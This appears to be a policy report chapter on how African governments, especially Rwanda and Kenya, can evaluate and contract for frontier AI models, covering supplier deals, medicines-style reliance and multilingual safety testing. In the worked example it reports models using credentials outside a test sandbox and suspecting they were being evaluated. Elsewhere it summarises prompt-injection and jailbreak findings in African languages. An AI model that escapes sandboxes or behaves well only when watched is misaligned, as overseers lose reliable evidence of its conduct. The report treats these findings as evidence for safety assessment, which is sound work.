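Rwanda has the broadest published agreement of any African state with a frontier developer. In February 2026 it signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to Anthropic, government software teams get Claude, the programming tool Claude Code, training and usage credits. The company will also support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. The memorandum incorporates an earlier education agreement, which included 2,000 Claude licences for educators and Chidi, a learning companion that Anthropic (2025) planned to bring to hundreds of thousands of learners across Africa.

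The Rwandan government's account, *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI* (Ministry of ICT and Innovation), leaves out the credits and the number of licences. Neither party's account gives a model version, a price once the credits run out, rules for data or a way to end the arrangement. Harris (2026) noted in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda's AI future — or its dependence?* that the parties had not shared the details. Sofi (2026) goes further in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government*, saying that the agreement has no disclosure provisions on what happens if Anthropic's strategy changes. Since the text isn't public, an assessor should record those terms as unpublished rather than absent.

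Sofi argues more convincingly that the memorandum creates dependence even though it isn't binding. Rwanda can leave at any time, but it probably can't force Anthropic to keep supplying credits, and each month more government software and clinic procedures depend on Claude.

OpenAI is also entering Rwanda's clinics. Its Horizon1000 programme with the Gates Foundation aims to reach 1,000 primary health clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda (Adegoke 2026, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*). Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are to follow, according to EMPHNET's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*. The tools are meant to help with patient intake, triage, referrals and medical information in local languages. The partners committed up to $50 million, or at most $50,000 a clinic. GeekWire explained that this sum combines funding, technology and technical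 support, so the cash share is unknown. With Horizon1000, Rwanda will have two competing American developers in its health system, which could be an advantage if the ministry makes sure that one can replace the other.

Other agreements commit the companies to less. In June, Kenya was still in talks about hosting an OpenAI training academy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy*). Terms can be vague outside Africa too. OpenAI's November agreement with Chile is non-binding and sets no investment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*). In Nigeria, Google's charitable arm gave ₦2.8 billion in 2024 to a non-profit, Data Science Nigeria, for AI training alongside the communications ministry. A training grant like this doesn't tie any ministry's services to Google's models.

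Microsoft's largest Kenyan project shows how an agreement can shrink. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre to provide cloud services to government and business. It was due to open in May 2026, but construction has not begun. Microsoft asked for a guarantee that Kenyan public bodies would buy a set amount of computing every year, and the government would not commit to as much as Microsoft wanted, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*. Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that President Ruto instead blamed electricity, saying the centre would need a third of the country's installed capacity. It also reports that unnamed officials said the Treasury had never approved the project.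 The companies had planned to begin with 100 megawatts, about a thirtieth of installed capacity, so the dispute over guaranteed purchases explains the failure to start better than electricity does.

*A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in May that the project may go ahead at a smaller size, and *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described it as stalled in September. In October Microsoft confirmed to Capital FM that it plans to close part of the engineering centre it opened in Nairobi in 2019, though it will keep some staff in Kenya. Officials who saw that centre as a source of bargaining power should now give it less weight. But Kenya avoided a purchase guarantee, which would have committed its budget to one company's cloud for years, whatever a competitor charged.

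Africa has 0.6 per cent of global data centre capacity, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026). Donors fill some of the gap. At a forum in Nairobi in February, Italy and its partners announced 1.5 million hours of time on specialised AI chips for 130 African innovators, with further credits from Amazon and Microsoft, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026). Each recipient gets about 11,500 hours on average, enough to run one chip for 16 months. That is plenty for a start-up adapting an existing model, but all 1.5 million hours together would run a cluster of 10,000 chips for only about six days.

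Some governments are spreading their dependence over several partners. TechArena reported that Kenya, India and Italy agreed to develop AI services jointly, emphasizing voice models in African languages and local ownership of data. Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo have joined with the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, to extend Nigeria's work on language models to other countries (Whitehead, 2026, *GSMA and Five African Governments Launch ATLAS Umoja AI*). Models like these could handle routine tasks such as answering questions about farm subsidies, but a ministry that needs frontier capability will still have to get it from one of a few companies.

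### Money for rule-making

Britain funds the development of Kenya's policy on AI and emerging technologies and offers expertise when Kenya asks for it, according to iAfrica. Kenya's ICT ministry leads the process, and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy group, is the main implementing partner. The policy was due by June 2026, but the ministry didn't publish its draft for comment until late July.

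Britain has its own interests as a funder. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British government runs the institute whose test results Kenya would probably rely on. If British money had influenced the draft, it should reflect Britain's interest in frontier safety, but the ministry did not list safety among its aims when it invited comments. The subtler risk is that a donor can decide which questions receive funding for workshops and consultants.

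UNDP (2026) describes Rwanda's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution as having an "increasingly influential role" in AI policy. The centre belongs to a network run by the World Economic Forum, and large companies pay for much of the Forum's work. Rwandan officials should therefore ask which of those companies also sell AI to the government.

Aid can come with conditions that later limit a regulator. A health agreement between Kenya and the United States, worth about $2.5 billion over five years, gives American officials access to Kenyan health information systems, according to *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid* (George, 2026). In October, Kenya's Court of Appeal temporarily allowed the agreement to proceed while a challenge to its data provisions continued. Uganda's version gives American officials real-time access to nine national health data systems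 for seven years, but requires personal identifiers to be removed from shared data.

A state can refuse foreign money for drafting, but then it may have no policy at all. It can instead ask a regional body to pool contributions from several donors, which dilutes each donor's influence but usually takes longer. Most states will accept the money. They can protect themselves cheaply by publishing the amount, the terms of reference and every drafter's employer, and by paying at least one drafter from the national budget. Foreign-funded drafting has failed if no serving official can explain why a clause is in the text.

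### How small medicines agencies rely on others

Small medicines regulators have long had too few specialists to examine the complex products that companies ask to sell, and AI officials now face the same problem. Many of these regulators practise reliance, which means they use another authority's assessment in their own decision but remain responsible for that decision. Under recognition, by contrast, an agency accepts the foreign decision itself.

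WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends that agencies use other regulators' work whenever they can and save their own staff for work that only a local agency can do, such as monitoring products on the local market and overseeing local manufacturers and distributors.

The longest-running African example for new medicines is probably ZaZiBoNa, named after its founders, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. Their agencies had long backlogs and kept losing staff when they began working together in October 2013, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. All 16 states of the Southern African Development Community now take part in some form, and nine are active members that can assess applications themselves.

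A company that wants a joint review of a medicine applies to at least two countries and pays each one's fee. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* describes how a lead assessor, called the rapporteur, and a second assessor examine the file, after which assessors from all the active countries discuss their report. The group issues a recommendation and one combined list of questions. Each country still decides whether to register the medicine, because no regional law allows a common approval.

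*Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* reports that ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications by December 2021, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation. That was slightly over its target of 330 days but much faster than some members' own procedures. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* found that South Africa took a median of roughly four years to approve a new active substance between 2015 and 2018. This comparison overstates ZaZiBoNa's advantage, because ZaZiBoNa mostly reviews generic medicines, which are easier to assess.

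A shared assessment doesn't help much if national offices then take months to act on its recommendation. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries* explains that members delayed registration by sending companies their questions about the same product at different times. In Mozambique the final authorisation step alone took more than 180 days, compared with a target of 14 in South Africa, according to *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries*.

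Relying on a central assessor can be even faster. Under a WHO procedure for diagnostic tests, which 41 national authorities have joined, countries registered 38 products in an average of 71 days. These figures all measure speed, not whether the agencies caught more unsafe products, so an AI official who cites them should promise only a quicker decision.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) has published a guide to reliance for medical devices, which vary widely and develop quickly. An AI ministry may find it a closer model than the guidance on medicines.

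### A procedure for a frontier model

An official can adapt the medicines procedure to a frontier model. One trained officer could follow the adapted procedure in about two weeks for a product that a bank, hospital or ministry wants to deploy.

1. **Choose reference authorities before any case arises.** Candidates include the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Commission's AI Office, as well as private evaluators such as METR. Choose at least two from different countries, because a change of government can change a tester's priorities. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025 and gave it a more commercial brief.
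2. **Collect the evidence.** Start with the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Add the developer's safety framework and every outside evaluation, and ask the developer for what it hasn't published. A refusal goes in the file.
3. **Check that the evidence matches the product.** Compare the exact version, the safeguards around it and the way users will reach it (an app, a cloud service or a local copy). Compare the use as well, since a test of programming skill says little about medical advice.
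4. **List what nobody has tested locally.** This usually includes local languages, national treatment guidelines and local kinds of fraud.
5. **Decide for one use and one period.** The answer can be yes, yes with conditions, not yet or no, and it lapses when the version changes.
6. **Record the reasons in two pages.** Name the officer who decided, and publish the record unless there is a security reason to withhold it.

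The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert research review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, can help an officer learn which questions to ask on a first reading of a system card. Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy* notes that the 2026 edition gives policymakers a shared account of AI's capabilities and risks without recommending specific policies. The report doesn't cover models released after its publication, and it can't establish whether a particular model suits a particular hospital.

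The procedure goes wrong when an officer reads only the conclusion of a foreign report and copies it into a form. The failure is easy to see because every file ends in approval, the list of untested matters is empty, and the reasons repeat the developer's phrases.

### Claude Fable 5.2, worked through

Suppose Rwanda's health ministry wants nurses to use Claude Fable 5.2 for triage, and government programmers want it for their own work. Anthropic released the model in November 2026 alongside a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, from a line that began under restricted access because of its hacking capabilities.

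Some of the most useful safety evidence the officer finds concerns Mythos 5.2, the sibling of Fable 5.2. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The officer therefore has to write to Anthropic to ask how far these results apply to Fable 5.2.

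The ministry also needs to ask about the safeguards. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If Fable 5.2 works the same way, a nurse who asks about a dangerous infection might get an answer from a model that the ministry has never assessed.

For an outside view, the officer turns to the UK AI Security Institute (2026), which tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Its developer, Anthropic, says this suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The good results are still evidence, but mainly of how the model acts when it suspects it is being tested.

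The evidence also fits the two uses unequally. Rwanda's programmers would give the model access to files and passwords, which is close to what the test environment measured. Nothing in those figures bears on a nurse with a feverish child in front of her and a question in Kinyarwanda. The officer searches the system card for the language, for triage and for treatment guidelines, and writes a page number or "not found" beside each. The resulting record might read:

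> The model is approved for software work until 31 May 2027, on test systems only, with no access to live passwords or patient records. It is not yet approved for use in clinics. The ministry will first run 300 past cases through it in Kinyarwanda and have two clinicians mark the answers. The evidence is the developer's system card and one foreign government's test of a related model. The main doubt is that the related model often suspected it was being tested. This decision lapses if the supplier changes the model.

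A different officer might reasonably allow a small pilot in clinics immediately, because Rwanda has only one health worker per 1,000 patients and delay also harms people. The officer would then have to record who checks the model's advice before a patient receives it.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

When a southern African medicines agency relies on a European one, it relies on the decision of a regulator that examined the medicine, had the power to refuse it, and published its reasons. No authority licenses frontier models in this way. The UK institute tests some of them and reports what it finds, but it chooses which results to publish. It does not approve or reject models, so an official who writes that Britain has "cleared" one is mistaken.

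Developers also produce much of the evidence about their own models. Drug companies run their own trials too, but regulators tell them what to measure, inspect the hospitals where the trials take place and can prosecute fraud. A developer of frontier models mostly chooses its own tests and often designs them. Its system card can be candid, sometimes even about embarrassing results, but an officer should still give most weight to findings that outsiders have reproduced or that reflect badly on the developer.

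A small agency that relies on a foreign agency's approval of a medicine has to know that the tablets in its pharmacies are the ones the foreign agency examined. Makers must tell the regulator if they change a medicine after approval, but a developer can change a cloud model's instructions and filters overnight, and the customer may notice only that some answers have changed. A model that detects a test may also behave better during it than afterwards, whereas a tablet works the same way in a trial as outside it.

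Finally, an agency approves a medicine for particular conditions, but people put one language model to thousands of uses, and a foreign test can cover only a few of them. AI officials should therefore expect foreign test results to rule out some models and uses, but not to prove that the remaining uses are safe.

### Open-weight models

These arrangements depend on a developer that can respond to a government's requests. A ministry that downloads an open-weight model usually accepts a standard licence that restricts the user and commits the developer to little. The developer cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies or withdraw a dangerous version, and it has no duty to notify anyone when something goes wrong. People with modest technical skills can also retrain such a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

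In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated in December that the best open-weight models trail the best publicly available closed ones by about three months. If a state persuades a closed developer to block some harmful use, criminals may have a freely available model of similar general ability about three months later. The lag may be longer for particular dangerous skills. Agreements with developers can't keep a capability out of the country, but they still protect the state's own services.

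Open weights also have advantages for a careful deployer. The model changes only when the deployer changes it, so a test result stays valid, and an officer can use a digital fingerprint to confirm that the hospital's file is the one a foreign institute tested. Patient data can stay in the country, and no company can raise the price of a copy the hospital already holds. Mutale Nkonde, a visiting policy fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Harris that the Chinese developer DeepSeek would be Rwanda's best potential partner, partly because of its lower cost.

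In return, the hospital takes over the developer's work, so it needs the machines, staff to secure them and its own tests for misuse. Outside testers have evaluated some of these models. CAISI, an American government body, tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that software agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data. The American government has an interest in steering buyers away from Chinese models, so an official should look for a second tester before acting on that figure.

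### Terms to ask for

A ministry should put protections in the contract or order under which it receives the service, not in a non-binding memorandum. Harris describes, for example, how Nigeria recently defeated a claim by a British contractor, European Dynamics UK, over a digital infrastructure project because, under the contract, the work counted as delivered only after it had passed an acceptance test.

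| Term | Sample wording | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | "The supplier shall tell the ministry within 72 hours of learning of a serious incident that could affect this service, wherever it occurred." | Ask for a yearly list, even if it is empty |
| Version notice | "The supplier shall give 60 days' notice before it replaces or withdraws the model version named in the annex, and shall report material changes to its safeguards." | Compare the version in the service records with the annex each month |
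| Data | "The supplier shall not train models on the ministry's data and shall delete it within 30 days of the end of this contract." | Obtain a signed deletion certificate |
| Price after credits | "For 24 months after free credits end, the price shall not exceed the public price on the date of signature." | Put the full future cost in the budget now |
| Exit | "On termination the supplier shall return all records and instructions in an open format within 30 days and shall continue the service for up to six months at the same price." | Move one service to another model once a year |

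Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, so it should find part of the version clause easy to accept. If the ministry can get only two of these clauses, it should probably choose version notice and exit. Without version notice, its safety assessment could become out of date without the ministry knowing. The exit clause would give the ministry some leverage when it asks for the others later.

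### Capture or the cheapest safety available

Ayantola Alayande, a researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, told Harris that the Rwandan announcement was about adoption rather than local capacity, and called it "a nice way to put market capture". He argued that training public programmers on one company's tools locks the government in, and that companies that wanted Africa to be independent would invest in local computing. George compares free credits to tied aid, which recipients must spend on the donor's goods and which, by OECD estimates, can add 15 to 30 per cent to a project's cost. A ministry that receives credits can still change supplier, but the credits steer it towards the donor. Anthropic's half of a $200 million programme with the Gates Foundation, for example, consists of Claude credits and technical support.

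Sofi cites the earlier case of Huawei, which built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G network through commercial deals. Governments that later wanted to change supplier found it prohibitively expensive. A regulator may also go easy on a supplier it depends on. For example, a health ministry that relies on Claude would find it hard to publish a harsh assessment of it.

The argument for relying on foreign developers and evaluators is that a state would otherwise be worse off. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, regards the Rwandan agreement as a positive step because it gives the country's educators access to the latest models. A government that refused foreign models would get weaker services, and its citizens would still use foreign chatbots on their phones, without any contract between the government and the developer. Similarly, a small state cannot get the early access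 to models that the British institute has, but one officer who reads the institute's results can catch some of the same problems.

The two sides are mostly discussing different things. The argument for borrowing is strongest for safety evidence, because a report from London is just as useful to Kigali if five other governments have read it, and reading it creates no obligation. The argument about capture is strongest for the supply of AI systems, where habits, data and software become tied to one company. The Gates Foundation has partly conceded the point about capture, since the African language data from its programme with Anthropic will be public for any developer to use.

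A government can use foreign evaluators' evidence freely and still be strict about suppliers. It can test how dependent it is on a supplier by moving one live service to a competitor's model for a week and recording what breaks. If nearly everything does, it should renegotiate before the supplier's credits run out, because afterwards the supplier will know that the government can't leave.

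## Testing models in local languages and sharing the work

Foreign testers can supply most of the evidence about a frontier model, but few of them can judge its answers in languages such as Kiswahili, Hausa or Kinyarwanda. Local nurses, teachers and police officers can, so testing in local languages is the contribution to frontier safety that states with limited regulatory capacity are best placed to make. The results help these states' own hospitals and banks, and also help developers, who sell the same model in many countries.

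Models learn a language from text, and they learn to decline dangerous requests largely from examples that people have written or checked. Both are plentiful in English and scarce in most African languages. Safety evaluation has also concentrated almost exclusively on English, as Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TukaBench*.

A developer's claim to have tested "in a dozen languages" may also be weak evidence of adequate testing in any one of them. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited the Hausa, French and Swahili (Kiswahili) content of 20 safety datasets. Some text that the compilers described as native had been machine-translated from English, and several datasets reused the same raw material. The audit found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. An official assessing a multilingual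 claim should ask how many of the test questions were in the relevant language, who wrote them and how many people checked them.

### What tests in African languages have found

Akinode and colleagues gave models harmful requests in English and seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Kiswahili and Yoruba. Two translators per language corrected machine translations of the requests. Another model then classified each answer as harmful, refused or off-target. An off-target answer neither helps nor declines, usually because the model hasn't understood the request. The table gives averages for the African languages except isiXhosa.

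| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Off-target, English | Off-target, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8% | 17.2% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusals fell from 78.1 per cent in English to 62.7 per cent in the African languages, but the models gave only slightly more harmful answers on average, because off-target answers replaced most of the lost refusals. Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model of the kind a start-up in Nairobi might choose, gave more than twice as many harmful answers in African languages, while the larger Claude Opus 4.8 gave fewer. A ministry therefore has to test the model that its hospitals use.

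Local content mattered as well as language. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to none of 100 requests translated into Kiswahili, but to 11 of 100 that native speakers had adapted to African places and institutions. In English, the same adaptation raised the count from 1 to 7. A test that only translates American questions will probably make a model look safer than it is.

Refusal rates can mislead even more when a model doesn't know the language well. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model refused all 500 harmful requests in Hausa, but the judge rated 96.2 per cent of those refusals as low quality because the model could barely write Hausa. The model was also unhelpful on 74.4 per cent of harmless requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), from the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Cameroon,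 reports the opposite result from the same weakness. Models that refused up to 69 per cent of harmful requests in English refused as few as 0 per cent in Yoruba, because they failed to understand them. A model that doesn't know the language can score anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how the tester counts its confused answers.

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test, with about 1,000 questions in each of ten African languages, checked by three paid native speakers per language. It scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they handled risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 68.5 and 87.5, and Meta's small, older Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Another OpenAI model did the scoring and may have favoured Luna. Even so, the safety gap between English and the African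 languages looks nearly closed for the strongest commercial models and wide for the small open-weight ones that a hospital could afford to run itself.

Developers do fix weaknesses that outsiders measure. Onuoha and colleagues recount that a 2023 model gave unsafe answers to about 83 per cent of one set of hostile requests in Swahili. Developers had largely fixed that weakness by 2026, but another, which is harder to test for, still led models to give harmful answers in low-resource languages 42 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the model and language.

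Developers could hire Kenyan graders themselves without involving the state, but they would then choose the questions and decide what to publish. Nor can they yet automate the grading. When native speakers checked 1,500 answers for Akinode and colleagues, the automated judge's grades matched theirs on 80 per cent of answers in Kiswahili and only 57 per cent in Amharic.

### The International Network and Kenya's seat

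The International Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, the only African member, sent its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, to the meeting, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Older documents use the original name for the same body.

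It is harder to establish whether Kenya, which has a seat in the network, has a testing body. The network's reports list a "Kenya AISI" (AI safety institute) and name four people as its contributors. Yet *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) stated that no African country hosted a dedicated AI safety institute or office. Adan and colleagues credit Kenya AISI with a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but found no public record that it has its own computing power. Adan and Wiaterek contributed to both papers, so the disagreement may be over what counts as an institute. One of the four Kenyan contributors also co-wrote the Segun paper, which gives her affiliation as the AI Action Lab.

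Kenya's strategy treated its risk and safety institute as still to be built. An assessor can check whether Kenya AISI has been formally established by asking for the legal instrument that created it and its line in the Treasury's estimates. If neither exists, Kenya has capable people doing the work but no institution to continue it when they leave.

### The joint tests

The network's members have published three joint tests, and Adan and colleagues found no later one by October 2026. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American institute ran a benchmark in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot's report documents no African role in that analysis.

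The second, in February 2025, dealt with language directly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round a model's instructions. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for graders. Native speakers at each institute then graded the answers.

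On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. The Kenyan graders found answers that opened with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions, and several that were entirely in English. They also found that the automated judge had wrongly classed an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as no refusal.

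These results come from a single run with few graders, and developers have since released much stronger models. The report also labels the two models A and B without saying which is which. A Kenyan bank could learn from the report that its choice of model might matter a great deal, but not which model to choose.

The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. It was the network's first chair, according to Mabonga in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Outside the two leaders, Singapore and the United Kingdom, France was the only other member to contribute new tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) includes Kenya's analysis of the results in Kiswahili.

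In the third test, automated judges disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of results, depending on the judging model, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the February test, disagreement had exceeded 5 per cent in six languages, and Kiswahili was not one of them. In Kiswahili, the judges were therefore least reliable on fraud by an AI agent, the kind of task a Kenyan regulator most needs to understand.

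Adan and colleagues coded the role of every member in the three tests and found no record of Kenya running a model in any of them. They argue that a state that writes tasks for others to run takes part in an evaluation without gaining the ability to evaluate. There is no record of Canada running a model either, so income doesn't explain the pattern, and the reports may leave out some of what members did. Leaving the computing to Singapore may be a sensible division of labour for a team of four, but when a developer releases a new model, Kenya cannot repeat the test without asking someone else.

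Before the next joint test, Kenya should ask for written permission to reuse the tasks and tools, and for direct access to at least one of the models. The equipment does not have to be expensive. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of 100 prompts in English and five other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, on a small open-weight model. The test took about two hours on an ordinary personal computer.

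### What companies promised in New Delhi

Officials who ask developers about language testing can cite the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies signed at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI, according to DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026). Nolan reported that the companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages. The Indian government wanted the usage data as evidence on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good'*. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the language commitment the first of its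 kind and note that it is not binding.

Evidence that companies are keeping these promises needs careful reading. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published studies in 2025 of how people use their chatbots, so a new study is evidence of change only if it adds something, such as figures for Kenya or for conversations in Hausa. Google's charitable arm helped to pay for AfriGuard, but that money supported outside researchers and does not replace Google's own results. In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the African Observatory on Responsible AI called stronger implementation of the commitments essential.

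An official can use the letters that test the ministry's bargaining weight to check the language promise as well. In each letter, the official should name the model version that a public body uses and ask how many safety questions the company put to that version in Kiswahili, who graded the answers and what share were unsafe. A reply that gives only the number of languages the company covers does not answer these questions.

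### A test with 200 questions

A ministry can also run a small test itself. Suppose a Kenyan hospital and a bank want to use the same model, and the ministry suspects that it gives unsafe answers more often in Kiswahili than in English. The number of questions needed in each language is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the share of unsafe answers in English and p₂ the share in Kiswahili. The figure 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, which means that if the two languages were equally safe, the test would wrongly report a difference about one time in 20. The figure 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, the sum is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196, or about 200 questions per language.

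Detecting smaller differences takes far more questions. A rise from 10 to 15 per cent takes about 680 per language, and the average rise in harmful answers that Akinode and colleagues measured, from 15.8 to 17.2 per cent, would take about 11,000. A gap as wide as the one they found for Claude Haiku 4.5 would take only about 80. Dividing the 200 questions among five kinds of harm leaves 40 for each, enough to detect only a rise from 10 to about 35 per cent. A small test should therefore report one main result and treat the rest as leads for further testing.

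#### Questions and graders

Local people should write the test questions instead of translating foreign ones. Bank staff know how mobile money fraud works, and nurses know which dangerous remedies patients ask about. The questions should also fit local law. In the February test, the Canadian team found that a question about copying a T. S. Eliot poem did not test for misuse in Canada, where the copyright had expired. The ministry should add about 50 harmless questions, because a model that fails those hasn't understood the language, and its refusals of harmful questions are then weak evidence that it is safe.

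Three native speakers grade each answer as unsafe, refused, helpful or off-target, and the majority decides. Graders should not know which model wrote the answer or how an automated judge graded it. The Japanese team pointed out that graders in the joint test could see both. The material can be distressing, so the ministry should give graders safety training, breaks and access to support, as Azime and colleagues did.

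#### What it costs

The table assumes that writers and graders earn Sh1,000 an hour and that a coordinator costs Sh6 million a year, the same figure used earlier for a specialist.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write 250 questions in both languages | 15 minutes each | Sh62,500 |
| Second speaker checks them | 5 minutes each | Sh21,000 |
| Three people grade 500 answers | 3 minutes each | Sh75,000 |
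| Coordinator | One month | Sh500,000 |
| Fees for using the model | About $50 | Sh6,500 |
| Total | | Sh665,000, about $5,200 |

Testing a second model with the same questions would add only about Sh80,000 for grading and fees, so the ministry should test at least two. It should publish the models' names and the rates, but withhold the questions that drew harmful answers and send them privately to the developer.

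### Who should host the work

A ministry can pay for a single test from its consultant budget. Repeating the test for every new model version requires a permanent host institution, for which there are four candidates.

**A university unit** could start soonest, because universities already have the people. Of the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, only two controlled both the design and the resources. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for about 20 hours on high-end chips with a Hewlett Foundation grant. A group at South African universities had no dedicated funding and used its own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer native speakers. But all 12 projects relied on temporary resources, and researchers are rewarded more for a new paper than for repeating last year's test. A ministry can counter this by paying for one permanent post and buying a test every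 year.

A regional centre would suit languages that cross borders. Kiswahili is an official language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so one test could serve three governments. They could divide the work as ZaZiBoNa's medicines agencies do, with one country leading on each language and another checking its work. The African Union's planned centre of excellence could take this on, but it has no staff or budget, so governments would first have to assign people to it and agree who pays them.

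**An African AI safety institute** is the most ambitious option. Segun and colleagues propose one in a five-point plan that also includes an annual African Union forum and an early warning system with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages. The institute has no staff or money yet, and few governments have a team to contribute. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8 per cent of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability. At $5,200 a language, a round of tests in 25 languages would cost about $130,000, a small sum for a continental body. A permanent staff with enough standing to ask developers for access before release would cost more. None of the 12 African projects documents having had such access.

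The Africa AI Council, which the Africa Declaration called for, now operates under Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments. The African Observatory describes the council as a place where governments, companies and civil society agree on practical priorities, and wants investors to support it because it already works. This makes the council a good channel for presenting results to a developer. Before relying on it for tests, a ministry should ask how many evaluators it employs and how much money its members have contributed.

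A state with few specialists should probably begin with a university unit on a multi-year contract, and share test questions and graders with neighbouring countries that use the same language. A continental institute will be easier to justify once several such units produce results every year. If governments create the institute first, it may spend its first years looking for staff.

The African Observatory describes a cycle in which African AI initiatives build up from nothing, run out of funds and collapse, and then the next one starts over. A seat on an international body can also bring a state no benefit if the same envoy attends every meeting and nobody at home tests models between meetings.

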